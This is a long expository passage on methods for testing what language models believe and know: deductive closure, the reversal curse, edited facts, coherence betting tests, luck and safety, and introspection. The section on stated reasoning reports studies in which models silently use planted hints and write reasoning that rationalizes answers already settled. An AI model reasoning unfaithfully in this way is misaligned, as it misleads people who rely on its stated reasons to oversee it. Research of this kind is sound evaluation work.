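The remaining option is to test only what follows from the model's beliefs in a set number of steps, such as one, two or five, and to report accuracy for each number. The count depends on what the tester treats as a step. In the notation that Arkoudas and Batzoglou give models for writing proofs, one step can use up to five earlier statements, and a more detailed notation would need several steps for the same inference. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits the number of statements that a single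 check can cover. A computer can run all the checks in reasonable time if this limit is fixed, whereas checking without a limit whether a model's probabilities fit together is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

### Answering at once or after reasoning

Letting a model write out its reasoning first can change whether it passes. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it without reasoning when given the preceding text from the original article. They counted it as known if the model answered four separate questions about it correctly more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across models, reasoning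 recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know without reasoning.

An immediate right answer is good evidence that the model already held the belief explicitly. A right answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning shows that the model can reach q within that budget, which is algorithmic knowledge. The model may have formed the belief while reasoning, perhaps by inferring it from other facts or making an educated guess, which is why Calderon and colleagues exclude reasoning from their measure of encoding. A test should allow reasoning if the model will always be allowed to reason in use, and exclude it if the aim is to predict what the model will do in a quick exchange.

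Reasoning can also change whether a model believes the premises. A model that believes p and p → q but not q can restore consistency by accepting q, giving up p, or giving up the conditional, and logic alone doesn't determine which. If the model reasons its way to "not q", the tester should ask about p again before concluding that closure failed.

### High probability is not closed

If believing a statement means giving it a probability above some threshold, closure fails even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a model gives each of 20 independent statements a probability of 0.95, and the threshold is 0.9. It therefore believes each one. But the probability that they are all true is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so it should not believe their conjunction. This is the same problem as the preface paradox, in which an author believes each sentence of a book but also believes the book contains a mistake.

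The failure requires at least two premises. If q follows from p alone, q is true in every world where p is, so a coherent reasoner gives q at least as much probability as p. With more premises, the conclusion's uncertainty (the probability that it is false) can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If three premises each have probability 0.99, the conclusion should get at least 0.97, and a tester can reasonably demand that. If 20 premises each have probability 0.95, their uncertainties sum to 1, so the guaranteed minimum for the conclusion is zero.

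Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, worked out exactly when a threshold produces closed beliefs. They assume every world has a nonzero probability. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 can then give closed beliefs that go beyond logical truths if and only if some world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined, and at least one less probable world exists.

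In their example, four worlds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Suppose these are a model's probabilities for who won an election: Alvarez, Brandt, Cole or Diaz. The condition holds for Alvarez, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, and for Brandt, since 0.3 is more than 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the model believes that Alvarez won and whatever follows from that. With a threshold of 0.9, it believes only that Alvarez or Brandt won and whatever follows from that. Both sets of beliefs are closed. With a threshold of 0.65, the set isn't closed. The model believes "Alvarez or Cole" and "Alvarez or Diaz", which each have a probability of 0.65. Together they imply that Alvarez won, but the model doesn't believe that, because its probability is only 0.6.

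For the 20 independent statements, the condition holds only for worlds in which 19 of them are false. The threshold would have to be within about 2 × 10^-25 of 1, and apart from logical truths, the model would believe only that the statements are not all false. Testers who define belief by a threshold therefore have to accept that closure usually fails, but they can still require the probabilities to be consistent with each other.

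### Facts learned in one direction

Uncertainty can't excuse a failure to draw a conclusion from a single premise. For example, if Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked it to name the celebrity child of the parents it had identified, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success.

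They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", so they knew which direction it had seen. Accuracy was 96.7% in that direction and 0.1% in reverse. Yet models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. They could therefore make the inference, but training on one direction had not given them the belief in a form they could use in the other.

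Newer models do better. Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 must have answered correctly in both directions for most facts, even without reasoning. Models were still less accurate on reverse questions than on direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, so they can often recognize an answer that they cannot produce. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to word order rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations. In its experiments, training on both orders made models almost equally accurate in both directions.

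A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may have learned each direction separately, so its success doesn't show that it derived one from the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words from either side of a gap. This raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 4B on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. When training never required a model to predict the first name in a fact, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. Inside Gemma, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model stores them separately. The analysis could have missed a more complicated link, but it gives testers a reason to use invented facts that appear in only one direction in training.

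Reversal tests also need facts that stay true when reversed. "A dog is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in a sentence may test whether a model makes an invalid inference instead of a valid one.

### Edited facts

Researchers can also edit a fact in a model and test whether its other beliefs change to match. Cohen and colleagues' *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts the model would have to add, change or delete to describe the world after the edit. For example, if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model would also have to place the Colosseum in France.

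Early editing methods mostly changed only the target fact, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that their performance fell as the number of logical steps grew. Later methods are only somewhat better. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 edits. Their accuracy on consequences that follow by logical rules ranged from 0.19 to 0.26. All three scored zero on one of the two kinds of two-step question, which may reflect a problem with the questions as well as the methods.

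These scores are better evidence about editing than about the effects of ordinary training. An edit changes a few weights and leaves in place everything else the model learned from texts in which Rome is in Italy. Slocum and colleagues did get models to use a false claim in related tasks by training them on thousands of documents.

Some of the supposed consequences don't follow, either. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit gives Alice a new father, Carol, and the model still names Rose as her mother. The paper counts this as inconsistent, using the rule that a person's mother is her father's spouse. But parents need not be married to each other, so the model's answers could all be true. Similarly, whether people in Rome would speak French depends on how long ago the city changed hands. *EVEDIT* (2024) proves more generally that if the edited fact contradicts beliefs the model is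 supposed to keep, every statement follows logically, and no answer can count as wrong. A tester therefore has to specify which old beliefs the edit replaces. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this with two lists. When an edit changes the president of the United States, the First Lady should change, while the capital, currency and language should not.

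### Mistakes a model can recognize

Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the consequences of an assertion as epistemic obligations. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. They tested whether models meet such obligations by comparing the proofs that models wrote with the same models' judgements about single steps.

Each model wrote proofs for 300 problems in abstract logic, and a program checked every step. Many proofs contained elementary errors. GPT-5.2, for instance, inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like inferring that it is Tuesday from "It is Monday or Tuesday". The researchers took one such step from each faulty proof and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. All nine models tested this way rejected their own steps and gave a correct counterexample each time.

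| Model | Proofs with a logical error (of 300) | Share | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

The stability index is 1 when none of a model's proofs conflicts with its separate judgements. GPT-5.2 scores 0.62, although only 19% of its proofs contain such a conflict, because the index uses a logarithm that magnifies small rates of conflict. Arkoudas and Batzoglou mistakenly read the score as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs contains a conflict.

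Every step they asked about was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have got the same perfect score, though it could hardly have produced the counterexamples. Stronger models have since appeared, but the result still matters for interpreting failures, because a model that fails to reach q after 50 steps may accept each of those steps when asked about it separately. GPT-5.2 made errors in about 0.9% of its proof lines. If errors were independent, 37% of its 50-line proofs would contain at least one.

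### Betting against a model's probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning they fit some probability distribution, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against that person. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to test 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range.

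In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 for the two combined. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the return falls in that range, a trader could buy the first two tickets from the model for $0.7833 and sell it the combined one for $0.8167. If the return falls in either range, the trader collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise no ticket pays, and in both cases the trader keeps about 3 cents.

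Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probabilities of all 14 events that can be built from four ranges, each in a separate conversation, and had a program find the most profitable bets. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ran from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. If it is 19.9 cents, at least one probability would have to change by 0.199 or more to make them coherent.

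95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so random sampling was not the main cause of its incoherence. When it saw all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. It could therefore make its probabilities consistent, but it didn't when it saw each question separately, much as the chatbot failed to connect amoxicillin with the allergy. The profit rose when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks, which in some cases increased it tenfold.

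*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a simpler check that compares the probabilities a model gives to nested events, such as a return above 2% and a return above 1%. The first event implies the second, so the first should never get a higher probability. This tests closure from a single premise without requiring a threshold for belief.

These tests don't require the tester to know the right answers, so they are useful for beliefs about the future. But coherent beliefs can still be wrong, as when someone is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. In Andrews and Sarkar's results, the more coherent models were usually more accurate too, but that need not hold elsewhere. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a test of coherence alone can rank a model that always abstains as highly reliable.

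Dragonevskiy found both problems in small models. When he trained one to avoid losing bets, some versions gave everything a probability of 0.5. Others became extremely confident in answers that were consistent but largely unrelated to the truth. Rewarding accuracy as well prevented most of these failures. He also found that averages over many subjects hid large differences. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the typical profit on negated and reworded statements was zero for capitals but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum is 0.5, which a model reaches if, for example, it is certain of both a statement and its negation.

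### Consequences that philosophers dispute

Some philosophers hold that knowledge isn't closed even for an agent with unlimited time to reason. Dretske concluded this from the zebra at the zoo, and Robert Nozick reached the same conclusion from sensitivity, the condition that the knower would not believe p if p were false. If the animal were not a zebra, the pen would probably hold another ordinary animal, and the visitor would not take it for a zebra. But if it were a painted mule, the visitor would still believe that it wasn't one. So on this view the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra and that zebras are not painted mules, but doesn't know that it is not a painted mule.

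The same reasoning applies to a language model. If Australia had made Melbourne its capital, the training texts would have said so, and the model would too. But if all those texts were wrong about the capital, the model would still believe that they were right. On Nozick's view, the model can know that Canberra is the capital without knowing that its sources aren't all wrong.

The main reply is that giving up closure has unacceptable consequences. Keith DeRose pointed out in 1995 that people who give it up must say things like "I know it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a painted mule", which sounds absurd. Nozick's condition also gives a strange result for the red barn among fakes that are never red. The belief that there is a red barn is sensitive, but the belief that there is a barn is not, because a fake of another colour might have stood in its place. The driver would then know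 that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn. Many philosophers therefore keep closure and prefer another account of the zebra, such as Lewis's.

The dispute is about knowledge (K) rather than belief (B). The visitor presumably does believe that the animal is not a painted mule, so Nozick's argument doesn't justify a model's failure to believe what follows from p. The dispute affects testers only when they go from testing belief to testing knowledge. They can avoid taking sides by reporting consequences such as "The sources are not all wrong" separately from ordinary ones such as "Sydney is not the capital".

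### Choosing consequences fairly

No tester can check every consequence of p, and the result can depend on which ones they choose. Suppose a model gets all one-step consequences right and 40% of three-step ones. It scores 94% on a test with 90 one-step questions and 10 three-step questions, but 46% if those numbers are swapped. A tester could also raise the score by including trivial consequences such as "Canberra or Paris is the capital of Australia".

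Arkoudas and Batzoglou require the tested judgements to be chosen independently of the judgements they are compared with. A tester can write down the rules for generating consequences, and how many to draw for each number of steps and premises, before seeing any of the model's answers. A program can then draw the consequences at random. If the model gets 90 of 100 right, its accuracy on everything those rules could generate is probably between about 83% and 94%. Reporting the results for each number of steps lets readers weight them as they choose. If the subject is small enough, the tester can avoid sampling, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their 14 events. Their measure of incoherence never falls as events are added, so models should be compared on the same events.

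The sample should also include statements that do not follow from p, to catch a model that agrees with everything. Before counting a missed q as a failure of closure, the tester has to confirm that the model believes the premises, preferably by asking about them several times. If the tester asks only once, some correct answers will be guesses, and the tester will mistake a missing belief in a premise for a failure of closure.

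## Checking that the answer is true and not lucky

A model can believe p, and most of what follows from p, and still be wrong. The truth axiom, Kp → p, rules out calling this knowledge, but nothing inside the model can show whether p is true. A probe's reading of "true" from the activations shows only what the model treats as true, and a confident mistake could produce the same reading. The tester therefore needs an answer key from outside the model. If the model's answer matches the key, the tester still has to check whether the model was right by luck.

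### Problems with the answer key

Answer keys contain mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that about 6.7% of the answers in the key to MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, are wrong. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a re-examined version with 5,700 questions and dropped 420 of them because of errors.

If 67 answers in a key of 1,000 are false, a model that knows every answer scores 93.3%. A model that scores 97% must share some of the key's mistakes. It may have memorized the key, or the model and the key may both have drawn on the same faulty web pages. A tester can catch shared mistakes only by checking the key against a source independent of the training text.

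When models answer in free text, another model often marks the answers, and the scores depend on which marker is used. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared texts that models wrote from true and altered data about Czechia and Slovakia. Kimi K3 rated the texts from altered data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. The difference was three to four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did the marking. Kimi K3 was preferred because it agreed better with human markers.

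Facts also change after training ends. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 and Spain won in 2026. A model trained in 2025 that called Argentina the world champions was right in May 2026 and wrong in August, although its weights had not changed. A tester using an answer key from 2025 would still mark it right. Each entry in the key therefore needs a date, and the tester has to recheck entries that could have changed.

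If a disputed proposition has no agreed answer, the tester can leave it out or replace it with one about who holds which view, such as "Most historians of the period reject this date". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that for stable facts, such as who directed a film, frequent edits to a database entry mostly reflect how busy the editors are, rather than change or dispute. Some propositions are true or false, but nobody can tell which. If nobody looked at how a coin landed, the tester cannot report Kp, but that alone does not justify reporting ¬Kp.

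### Tracking and safety as formulas

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowing p means tracking it. Besides truth and belief, he required sensitivity and adherence. In 1999, Ernest Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety. Let A > C mean "if A were true, C would be true", or more exactly that C is true in the closest worlds where A is true.

| Condition | Formula | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | ¬p > ¬Bp | Make p false and see whether the model stops believing it |
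| Adherence | p > Bp | Keep p true, change something irrelevant and see whether the model still believes it |
| Safety | Bp > p | Find similar situations where the model reaches the belief in the same way, and check whether it is true there |

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) applies Nozick's conditions to a soldier in a tank who correctly believes that someone is a civilian. If the soldier would still have believed this had the person been an enemy fighter, the belief is not sensitive, so Nozick would not call it knowledge.

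For adherence and safety, the closest worlds must include others besides the actual one. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so if only the actual world counted, every true belief would pass both tests. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) therefore defines safety over all the closest worlds in which the agent believes p.

The ordinary conditionals ¬p → ¬Bp and Bp → p are equivalent, but the counterfactuals ¬p > ¬Bp (sensitivity) and Bp > p (safety) are not, because they concern different worlds. Sensitivity depends on the closest worlds where p is false, however remote those are, while safety depends only on nearby worlds.

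Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement, largely because it conflicts with closure. Safety also has apparent counterexamples. In one by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives party guests correct directions, but the host has told her to say that the party has moved if she sees Michael. A guest who almost came dressed as Michael gets the correct directions and seems to know where the party is, though he could easily have been misled. So a failed safety test is strong evidence against Kp, but some philosophers would not treat it as decisive.

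### Changing the fact in a document

When the model gets p from a document, the tester can change the document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a test that uses two copies of a passage, identical except for a single name, date or number, which is invented in each copy, and asks the same question about both. A model that answers from memory, or from what such passages usually contain, will not give the right value for both copies.

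Current models usually follow the document, though this depends on the setting. Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

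The 99% figure is evidence that the model's beliefs are sensitive, but it is also a reason to doubt that they are safe. Suppose a model reads in a reliable newspaper that Alvarez won the mayoral election. Had she lost, the paper would have reported her loss and the model would have repeated it, so its belief is sensitive. But if forged articles could easily reach the prompt, the belief is unsafe, because the model could easily have believed in a victory that never happened. The tester has to examine where the documents come from as well as how the model reads them.

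None of this works for facts stored in a model's weights. Testing whether a model's belief that Canberra is Australia's capital is sensitive would require Australia to move its capital, people to write about the change, and someone to train the model again.

### Changing the prompt

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the fact it asks about, so it tests adherence. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models with public weights prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They then reworded the question but kept the false statement. The rate at which one model, Qwen3-14B, favored the true capital changed by as much as 95 percentage points.

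The belief that Warsaw is the capital is true in every one of these prompts, so strictly speaking no rewording can show that it is unsafe. But the model could easily have answered "London" using the same method. It is therefore better to apply safety to the question and ask whether the model could easily have reached any false answer by that method.

Changing a prompt can also reveal what an answer depends on. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a short function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 responses, so it had been relying on the names. If the function had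 multiplied by max − min instead, 2 to 9 would have been correct, and relying on the names would have produced the right answer.

### People with misleading surnames

For facts stored in a model's weights, the most practical test of luck uses questions where a shortcut would give the wrong answer. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives an example from BERT, an early Google model. BERT correctly answered that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but it also answered that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. This suggests that it was guessing from the names. When the researchers removed questions whose names gave the answer away, BERT's score on the LAMA benchmark fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

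In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as guessing from a name, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorized. But obscurity is only a rough guide to what a model has memorized, and a model may know a fact even when the name gives it away. The model may therefore know some of these facts, even though its answers are poor evidence that it does.

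The following numbers are invented to show how such a test works. A model names the nationality of 1,000 people. The surname suggests the right country for 900 of them and the wrong one for 100, such as a Brazilian called Tanaka. The model gets 20 of those 100 right and names the country the surname suggests for the other 80. Suppose it remembers the nationality of one person in five in both groups and guesses from the surname otherwise.

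| Surname | People | Right answers | Right answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the right country | 900 | 900 | 180 |
| Suggests the wrong country | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 200 |

The model scores 92%, but 720 of its 920 right answers, or 78%, are guesses from surnames. With only 100 misleading names, the share it remembers could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%. The estimate also assumes that the model remembers people equally well in both groups. Matching each misleading case with an equally famous person whose surname suggests the right answer would make this assumption more likely to hold.

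A model that does not remember a Japanese man called Tanaka might guess from his surname that he is Japanese. The guess is true, but the model would have said the same if he had been Brazilian, so the belief is not sensitive. Whether it is safe depends on who else the model might have been asked about. The guess could hardly have been wrong in a town where everyone called Tanaka is Japanese, but in this sample guessing from surnames gives the wrong nationality one time in ten, so it could have been wrong.

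Some surnames don't indicate a single country. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, so such names belong in neither group. Asking the model whether it recognizes the person is not a reliable test, because in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14–20% of names that the researchers had made up. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a person as recognized only if the model states a specific true fact that nobody could guess from the question.

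### Mathematical truths and a proof anyone can check

Neither sensitivity nor safety can separate knowledge from luck in mathematics. Because 97 is prime in every possible world, there is no world where it is not prime and the model still believes that it is. The sensitivity condition, ¬p > ¬Bp, therefore holds for any model. Safety is also trivial, since a belief that 97 is prime could not have been false. A model that called every number prime would pass both tests for 97.

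As with Warsaw, a tester can try the method on other questions. The model that calls every number prime also calls 91 prime, although 91 is 7 × 13. The tester can therefore mix true statements with equally plausible false ones and count how often the model accepts the false ones.

For a theorem, the tester can instead inspect the justification. In a computer-checked proof, a program confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the model's reputation or its account of its own thinking. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, and a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems (2026) describe a recent case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure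 quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

The proof shows why the theorem is true, but not how the model found it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report the committee's complaint that the earlier human work behind the proof did not get proper credit. A proof checker could not have detected this problem. Ordinary facts, such as which city is the capital of Australia, are very different from theorems because they cannot be proved from axioms.

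### Does stated reasoning show why the model answered?

Models usually give reasons when asked, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These reasons justify a belief only if they are good and the answer depends on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the second requirement as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also influences the answer directly.

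One common test plants a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1, and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning, but about 28.6% of the time in the answers they gave users. The rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

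Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of the same problem with ordinary prompts. Models seemed to lean towards an answer because of how a question was phrased, then wrote reasoning to support it.

Boppana and colleagues studied when a model settles on its answer. They cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at various points and tried to predict its final answer with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by having another model read the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could predict the answer. On harder graduate-level science questions, all three methods became more accurate together as the reasoning went on. The contrast was weaker in a second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. So when a model reasons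 at length about a simple fact such as a capital city, it has probably settled on the answer already. Its reasons may still be good, but the answer doesn't depend on writing them down.

Even a careful reader can't easily tell which steps of a model's reasoning affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models restart 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps began with the thought that there might be an error, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the reasoning found the important steps more often than chance, but missed many of them.

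A better test is to change whatever the stated reason mentions. If a model says that platypuses are mammals because they produce milk, the tester can describe an invented animal that is identical except that it produces no milk. If the model still calls it a mammal, the answer probably did not depend on milk. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help predict what happens when the prompt changes. Three tools for reading a model's activations did not improve such predictions.

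### Training data and cited sources

A belief could also be justified by the training documents it came from. Fierro and colleagues list methods for tracing an answer to its training data, including influence functions, which estimate how the model's answer would change if a given document had been left out of training. They don't try any of these methods on their platypus example.

Attribution works best for rare facts. If a village's population appears on only one page, removing that page from the training data should change the answer. But thousands of pages give Canberra as Australia's capital, so the influence of each page can be near zero even though the answer depends on all of them together. Testers also need the training data, which most companies keep secret. The OLMo models from the research institute AI2 are an exception, with public data, code and weights.

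A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. If ten thousand pages copy one mistaken figure, attribution will correctly identify them as the cause of the model's belief, but the belief will still be unjustified. The tester has to judge whether the documents are reliable and independent of one another.

Sources that a model cites are easier to check. The tester can confirm that the source exists and states p, then change the relevant sentence in the copy the model reads and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the source, however good it is. A model that answers from memory and then searches for a supporting page has a citation but may have no justification, because it did not base its answer on that page.

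### Must the model have reasons?

Simple reliabilism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, sets three conditions for knowing p: p is true, the subject believes p, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. On this view, a model's record of past answers is direct evidence of knowledge, even if the model cannot explain its answers.

Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states inside the believer or, in a stricter version, on what the believer can find by introspection. Suppose two hospitals run identical models on identical prompts, each containing the same laboratory figure, but one laboratory measured the figure and the other made it up and happened to be right. Nothing inside the models differs, so an internalist has to call both answers equally justified. A reliabilist who counts the laboratory as part of the process that produced the answer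 can say that only the answer based on the measurement is justified.

The stricter internalist demand is hard for a model to meet because its stated reasons often leave out what influenced its answer. Fred Dretske thought reliability was a better standard than justification for knowledge in animals, which cannot give reasons, and the same argument applies to models. However, reliability alone does not exclude luck. The driver among the fake barns had reliable eyesight but was still lucky to look at a real barn.

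The record also depends on how the tester groups the questions, which philosophers call the generality problem. The invented model above is 92% reliable about nationality and 20% reliable about people with misleading surnames, and both figures are correct. A record that includes such matched cases is more useful than an explanation to a tester deciding whether to rely on a model. Reasons matter most when someone else has to check the answer, as when a doctor reviews a suggested diagnosis.

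### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, proposes describing a process by the ways errors can be corrected. His unit of analysis is an "arrangement", which is a language model plus any documents, tools, sensors and reviewers that can affect a given answer.

A model inherits some correction from its training texts, because the people who wrote them had already caught many mistakes and training can preserve the results. A model's belief about Canberra benefits from this. Correcting a new error after training requires some current way for that error to change the answer, and a model without search has none for the 2026 World Cup final. The value of inherited correction also depends on why the writers revised their texts. A model trained on propaganda inherits the results of many revisions that the writers made to persuade people.

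Reynolds lists five requirements for live correction. Information about the subject must reach the arrangement, the arrangement must be able to detect a mismatch, the check must not repeat the original error, the mismatch must be specific enough to act on, and the arrangement must be able to improve the answer in time. In his example, an independent monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores the alert, so only the last requirement fails. A model trained against a proof checker has live correction during training and only inherited correction afterwards, unless the checker stays connected.

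His account predicts that each addition to a model will help with some tasks and not others.

| Addition | Should help most with | Should leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Conversational manner | Facts the raters could not check |
| Comparing several sampled answers | Inconsistencies | Errors that all the samples share |
| Retrieval of documents | Recent or documented facts | Questions that need a measurement or experiment |
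| Images or other sensor input | Recognizing objects | Calibrated measurement |

He predicts that a model with none of these will reproduce general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, which explains why invented citations can look convincing. Retrieval should reduce these errors in particular.

Reynolds also describes how the predictions could fail. In a proposed medical study, researchers would give a model retrieval and a measurement tool and ask it some questions that guidelines can answer and others that require a current measurement of the patient. If retrieval alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against the predictions. Another test would compare a checker related to the model with an equally accurate one developed independently.

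Two equally accurate checkers can differ in how many of a model's errors they catch. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and two checkers each judge 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The related checker catches 20 of the model's errors and wrongly rejects 20 good answers. The independent one catches 90 errors but wrongly rejects 90 good answers. Reynolds would therefore measure both the errors caught and the good answers rejected.

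He has not yet run these tests on real systems. He accepts that a simpler theory, in which performance depends only on the relevant information the arrangement has, predicts the same result in the medical study. He proposes fixing both theories in advance and comparing their predictions on new combinations of tasks and tools. He says his own theory loses if the simpler one predicts those results equally well.

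## Testing whether the model knows that it knows

A model may know the right dose of a drug without knowing that it knows, or it may not know the dose and be unaware that it doesn't. The first case would violate positive introspection (Kp → KKp), the axiom that S4 adds to system T, and the second would violate negative introspection (¬Kp → K¬Kp). Both axioms must hold if knowledge is only information in a system's state, but philosophers disagree about whether positive introspection holds for any stricter notion of knowledge.

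### The margin for error

Timothy Williamson's 2000 argument against positive introspection starts from a knower's limited ability to tell similar cases apart. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a tree and can judge the tree's height only to within a metre. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on by the tree's height in metres. From each world, only that world and its immediate neighbours are accessible. Let p be "the tree is at most 10 metres tall", which is true in worlds 0 to 10.

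| World | Accessible worlds | p | Kp | KKp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | 8, 9, 10 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | yes | no | no |
| 11 | 10, 11, 12 | no | no | no |

In world 9 the model knows p, because p is true in worlds 8, 9 and 10. But it cannot rule out world 10, where it would not know p, so it does not know that it knows. Each further K requires p to be true one world further away, so KKKp is false in world 8. Negative introspection also fails, because in world 10 the model does not know p but cannot rule out world 9, where it does, so it does not know that it does not know.

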